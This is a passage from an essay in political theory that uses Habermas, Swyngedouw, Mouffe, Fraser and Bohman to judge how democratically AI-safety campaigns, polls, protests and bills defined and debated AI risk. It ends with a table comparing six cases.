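Advocates can also reply that people learn about nearly every technical danger from experts. Nobody could feel the ozone layer thinning, for example. Chemists predicted in 1974 that the gases in spray cans would destroy it, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. If citizens could have acted only on dangers they noticed themselves, they would have had to leave the decision about these gases to chemists and manufacturers, and that would not have been more democratic.

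Relying on experts also constrains the public less when the experts disagree openly. *Public engagement with science* dates public criticism of the scientific elites behind American nuclear energy to 1969, when scientists and students at MIT founded the Union of Concerned Scientists. The public thus learned to question experts partly from other experts. In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas observes that when specialists apply their knowledge to a political problem, the value judgements in that knowledge become apparent and the specialists themselves divide. In 2022 he included disagreement among experts in the "enduring dissent" he expects of a working public sphere.

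Such dissent is common in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the same line of work. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction, while LeCun publicly dismissed the fear behind it. A citizen who sees them disagree has good reason to think that the matter involves judgement and that citing credentials cannot settle it.

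But people can choose between experts without helping to define the problem. A listener could side with Hinton or with LeCun and still hear nothing about who gets the money if AI works as planned. Critics of present harms raise that question, though many of them are academics too. The illustrators, students and neighbours of data centres raised it without academic credentials, which is better evidence than any dispute among professors that people can widen a definition they have been given.

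The public has also rejected part of the experts' definition of the risks, mostly by not responding to it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that specialists could not make the public adopt their priorities, which counts against the picture of a passive audience. However, not responding does not change the text of a bill. The organisers learn only that they need a different message, and they may look for one that builds support for the same bill.

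### Acclamation, tested messages and urgency

People who shout "no" on cue or sign a finished declaration are supplying acclamation. The best defence of such mobilisation is that Habermas does not judge each event separately. He measures public debate by the quality of the reasons people contribute, and regards a general consensus as unattainable anyway. Trenz says it is a technocratic misreading to treat public deliberation as a machine for producing consensus, because people are connected by a commitment to an argument that need not end. A march can start such an argument even if nobody deliberates during the march itself. *Habermas with a Whiff of Tear Gas*, an article about resistance to authoritarian governments, says that nonviolent campaigns are not themselves deliberative, but that some of what makes them succeed could also benefit public deliberation.

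This defence covers a rally, but it does not excuse an organisation that never argues anywhere. Ryan takes from Habermas the idea that a movement should aim both to win its demand and to revitalise the public sphere while doing so. The movements against nuclear power and genetically modified crops partly achieved the second aim. *Public engagement with science* describes how repeated protests against governments that merely informed people from above threatened those governments' legitimacy, and how the assessment of new technologies gradually came to involve more of the public. Pull the Plug pursues both aims when it organises a citizens' assembly, while PauseAI mainly pursues its demand.

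The complaint about tested messages is harder to answer from Habermas's work, because he seems to have held two views. In *Between Facts and Norms*, he expects movements to dramatise issues so that the media notice them. In his 2006 lecture, he lists dramatisation and simplification among the habits of commercial media that put people off politics. The views are compatible if the movements' drama leads people to an argument and the media's drama replaces it. A flag with the words "the thief of everything" about AI can prompt people to ask what it stole and from whom. A slogan that a campaign chose because it raised sign-ups among anxious parents may also prompt questions, but the campaign will keep it even if it doesn't.

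Ryan gives another reason to tolerate strategic talk. A legislator who justifies a private interest by appealing to public values cannot easily drop those values later if the debate is public and voters expect consistency. Ryan calls these "rather heroic ifs", yet Sanders and Casar relied on this mechanism when they quoted the companies' promises to stop if safety fell behind. Supporters could use it on campaigners too. If a nurses' union joins Irreplaceable because of what it said about jobs, and the 2027 federal agenda does nothing for jobs, the union can publish the original appeal and leave. An individual who gave an email address has no comparable way to hold the organisers to what they said.

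Urgency is the remaining worry, because people who believe they have only a few years to live will not want a long debate. Ryan discusses a passage in which Lenin compares his party to a small group marching along a precipice under enemy fire. People in that position can't stop to debate, so somebody must already know the way. Ryan doubts that political action is usually like this, and notes that the comparison has been a convenient excuse for tyranny. AI safety groups do not seek that kind of power, but people who believe time has nearly run out can still come to see every objection as a delay.

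Advocates have an unusually good reply, which is that a pause would stop the companies and leave the public free to argue. In most emergencies, leaders ask the public to stop arguing so that they can act. If the danger is real and near, citizens will never have the long discussion that Habermas wanted unless somebody slows development first. This argument supports a temporary pause much better than a permanent ban. If a hurried six-month pause proved to be a mistake, legislators could let it lapse, but they would have to pass another law to undo a permanent ban.

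### Swyngedouw on apocalyptic climate politics

Erik Swyngedouw, a geographer at the University of Manchester, argued that a cause can bring people on to the streets and depoliticise them at the same time. He made the argument about climate change, which he accepted was real, in *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010). It goes roughly like this:

1. Politicians, scientists and campaigners describe climate change as a catastrophe that threatens humanity as a whole.
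2. If everybody is a victim, conflicts between the people who gain and the people who lose from burning fuel seem beside the point.
3. The enemy becomes a thing, carbon dioxide, rather than the economy that emits it.
4. Scientists say how much of the thing is safe, and politicians argue only about techniques for staying within the limit, such as markets in emission permits.
5. Protesters ask the leaders already in office to act, and do not try to replace them or change the system they run.
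6. Millions of people can therefore take part without anyone asking what kind of society they want.

The talk of humanity carries over to AI almost unchanged, and Garibay-Petersen and colleagues made the same complaint about it there. But Sanders's attacks on billionaires show that a campaigner can warn of a common danger and still name opponents.

Superintelligence can also take the place of carbon dioxide. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations works a little like a limit on greenhouse gases, since both turn a dispute about how people should live into a number that specialists can monitor. But carbon dioxide comes from hundreds of millions of boilers and exhaust pipes, including the protesters' own, while only a few companies train frontier models. The marchers in February could walk past three of those companies' offices in an afternoon, and it is much harder to treat the enemy as a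 thing when it is a handful of companies with known addresses.

The step in Swyngedouw's argument about science does not apply well to AI. Climate scientists agree on the main facts, so a government can plausibly present a target as what science requires. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, so when a politician claims their authority, anyone can respond by quoting other researchers. If AI researchers ever agree, the argument will apply to AI more strongly.

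His point about addressing the people in charge is partly right. PauseAI asked chief executives for a promise, and the employees' letter of July 2026 asked the US government for help. But most people in a representative democracy who want a law have to ask a legislature for it, so if asking alone depoliticised a cause, hardly any cause would be political.

A pause also differs from a market in emission permits, which lets a company keep emitting if it pays. A pause would forbid some very rich companies to do what their investors are paying for. Swyngedouw could answer that campaigners want to stop one technology so that everything else can stay as it is, and he would be right about some of them. If PauseAI won its treaty, a warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates would notice no difference. This objection applies less to Irreplaceable's demand for "a say, a stake, and a slowdown",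 because a stake in the companies would change who benefits from AI.

Events since 2010 suggest that Swyngedouw also underestimated the public. In November 2018, hundreds of thousands of people in France blocked roads, at first over a rise in fuel tax that the government had defended as climate policy. They objected that people who had to drive to work would pay while richer people hardly noticed, but they did not dispute the climate science. The government dropped the increase, and in 2019 it convened 150 citizens chosen by lot to propose ways of cutting emissions "in a spirit of social justice". The target still came from experts and did not change, but the public had made fairness part of the problem. The public had less effect on the law, because President Emmanuel Macron later weakened or ignored many of the citizens' proposals.

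### Where radical democrats would judge differently

Swyngedouw drew partly on the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who disagrees with Habermas about what political argument can achieve. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she holds that every agreement excludes somebody and reflects who had the power to shape it. In her view, politics always involves a "we" and a "they", and people take sides out of passion and loyalty as well as for reasons. She argues that democracy should turn enemies, whom people want to destroy, into adversaries, whom they fight but whose right to fight back they accept.

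Mouffe would probably think less of the committee work on SB 1047 than Habermas would. Wiener and the Chamber of Commerce exchanged good arguments, but neither questioned that companies would keep building larger models. She would think more of the walkout, which was presented to people as a fight against "big tech CEOs". PauseAI US sees an advantage in the fact that worry about AI does not yet divide the parties. Mouffe might see a weakness, because people have been given no reason to fight for a cause that almost everybody supports in a survey.

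Habermas comes closer to Mouffe than his reputation suggests. He writes that people who care about the truth make political disputes fiercer and give them "a fundamentally agonal character", meaning that of a contest. He requires agreement only on the constitution, and he wants citizens to treat political adversaries as opponents and no longer as enemies, which is nearly the distinction Mouffe draws. They still differ over how a conflict ends. Habermas thinks opponents who contradict each other can both learn something, while Mouffe thinks some conflicts end only when one side prevails, and then only for a time.

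Both views seem right about different parts of the dispute over AI. A warehouse's owner and workers may never agree on who should get the gains from automation. But whether a model will resist being switched off does not depend on which side is stronger. A movement that treated this question as a matter of loyalty could not find out if it was wrong.

Habermas holds that public opinion can at most point officials in a direction. Bohman (1994), in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State*, objects that the people are then not sovereign. He wants majorities that have deliberated to make the decisions, provided that minorities can reasonably expect to influence and revise them. By his standard, influence in Parliament is a small achievement for three years of protest. He would not accept the polls on SB 1047 as a substitute for such decisions either, because the majority of respondents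 had not deliberated.

Austria gave its citizens the power Bohman has in mind in 1978, when a narrow majority voted against starting up a completed nuclear power plant. The plant never operated. Habermas allows for such votes in the rare cases where a fundamental issue has a clear enough structure. The Austrian issue did, because voters only had to decide whether one plant should operate. The question "Should anyone build superintelligence?" is less clear than it sounds, because voters would soon have to ask which systems count.

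According to *One size fits all?*, a study of how Austria and Switzerland involve the public in assessing technology, Austrian policymaking tends to treat political conflict as taboo, and nuclear energy became one of its main taboos. Genetically modified organisms became another after a highly successful public initiative in the 1990s demanded restrictions on them. Voters had decided a technical question instead of leaving it to engineers, and politicians then preferred not to raise it again. A popular decision can close a question almost as firmly as an expert one, even if the law still allows people to reopen it.

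Nancy Fraser, an American philosopher, would look first at who had a place to work out what the problem was. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), she criticised Habermas for imagining a single public in which people set aside their social rank. In practice, she argued, the dominant group's manners and vocabulary then count as neutral. She concluded that subordinated groups need "subaltern counterpublics", separate places where they can develop their own accounts of their interests and needs. Her main example was the American feminist movement, with its bookshops, journals, conferences and festivals. Women there found terms such as "sexual harassment" for their experiences, then took those terms to the wider public. Bohman accepts this part of her argument and adds that competing counterpublics make false arguments less likely to go unchallenged.

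AI safety is not a counterpublic in Fraser's sense, because she meant subordinated groups and this community has wealthy foundations and highly paid engineers. It does somewhat resemble one, since it has its own forums, vocabulary and conferences, and most people ignored it for years. But women who had been harassed named the harm and made experts and courts adopt the name, whereas people in AI safety named the danger and asked everyone else to adopt their name for it.

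Fraser would therefore give more weight than Habermas does to the illustrators, the students and the people who live beside data centres, and she would want each group to meet separately before joining a coalition. These meetings might not produce a common demand, and *Democracy, Complexity and Participation* warns against assuming that groups at the periphery have compatible aims or identities. An ironworker who would be well paid to build a data centre and a neighbour who dreads its noise both have grievances from their own lives, but listening to them will not make those grievances the same.

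### The six cases compared

The four questions produce different answers for each case:

| Case | Opening | Definition | Reasons | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A court could have rejected a company's decision to release a model | Outsiders changed the duties but hardly the harms | Written objections, answers and amendments | Vetoed; a lighter law followed |
| Opinion polls | None directly | Pollsters wrote every question | At best a short summary of each side | Influence only |
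| Pause protests | Asked governments whether companies may build the next generation of AI | Mostly fixed in PauseAI, more open in Pull the Plug | Few on the march, more in the discussions afterwards | Influence in Parliament |
| October walkout | Asked Congress and the public to set rules before development continued | People added grievances but could not alter the freeze | A workshop beforehand | Influence at most |
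| Sanders's bills | Would let Congress forbid superintelligence | Residents' objections shaped the March bill, a list of dangerous capabilities the September bill | Detailed public criticism, but no vote | None in law so far |
| Calls for oversight of laboratories | From freedom to warn to the power to block training | Employees, executives and lawyers | Good, but nearly all among specialists and campaigners | Voluntary measures by Anthropic |

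The cases differ little in effect, since only the successor to SB 1047 is in force. They differ most in who could define the problem and in how well people argued about it, and the arguments tended to be worse where more people could define the problem. The best arguments were about SB 1047 and the oversight of laboratories, where few outsiders could change which danger was discussed. Participants in the walkout raised the widest range of problems, but there is little sign that opponents of a freeze argued with them.

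The quality of argument depended largely on whether there was a text and somebody who had to deal with objections to it. The Chamber of Commerce could object to a specific clause in SB 1047. Legislators' staff then had to write an analysis, and Wiener needed votes. Nobody was obliged to answer protesters' placards, and survey respondents had no one to argue with. But people with lawyers can attack a clause most easily, which is a version of Fraser's point about neutral manners.

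How broadly people could define the problem depended largely on what the organisers needed from them. Irreplaceable and Pull the Plug needed many supporters, so they had a reason to welcome anyone with a complaint about AI. The sponsors of SB 1047 needed a definition that would survive in court, and each harm they added would have brought another opponent and another argument about wording. Sanders's two bills differ in the same way. In March he was gathering objections that towns had already raised, but in September he needed specialists because he had to describe a machine that did not exist.

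Local decisions on data centres are the main exception to this pattern. Residents could explain for themselves what was wrong to a council that had to vote and that the developer also wanted to persuade. Towns did not need to agree on a theory of AI, because each was deciding about a particular building. But a town cannot refuse a model that a company trains in another state, so residents who fear extinction have to go to Congress or a treaty conference. There they again depend on specialists to define the danger and on campaigners to get them heard.
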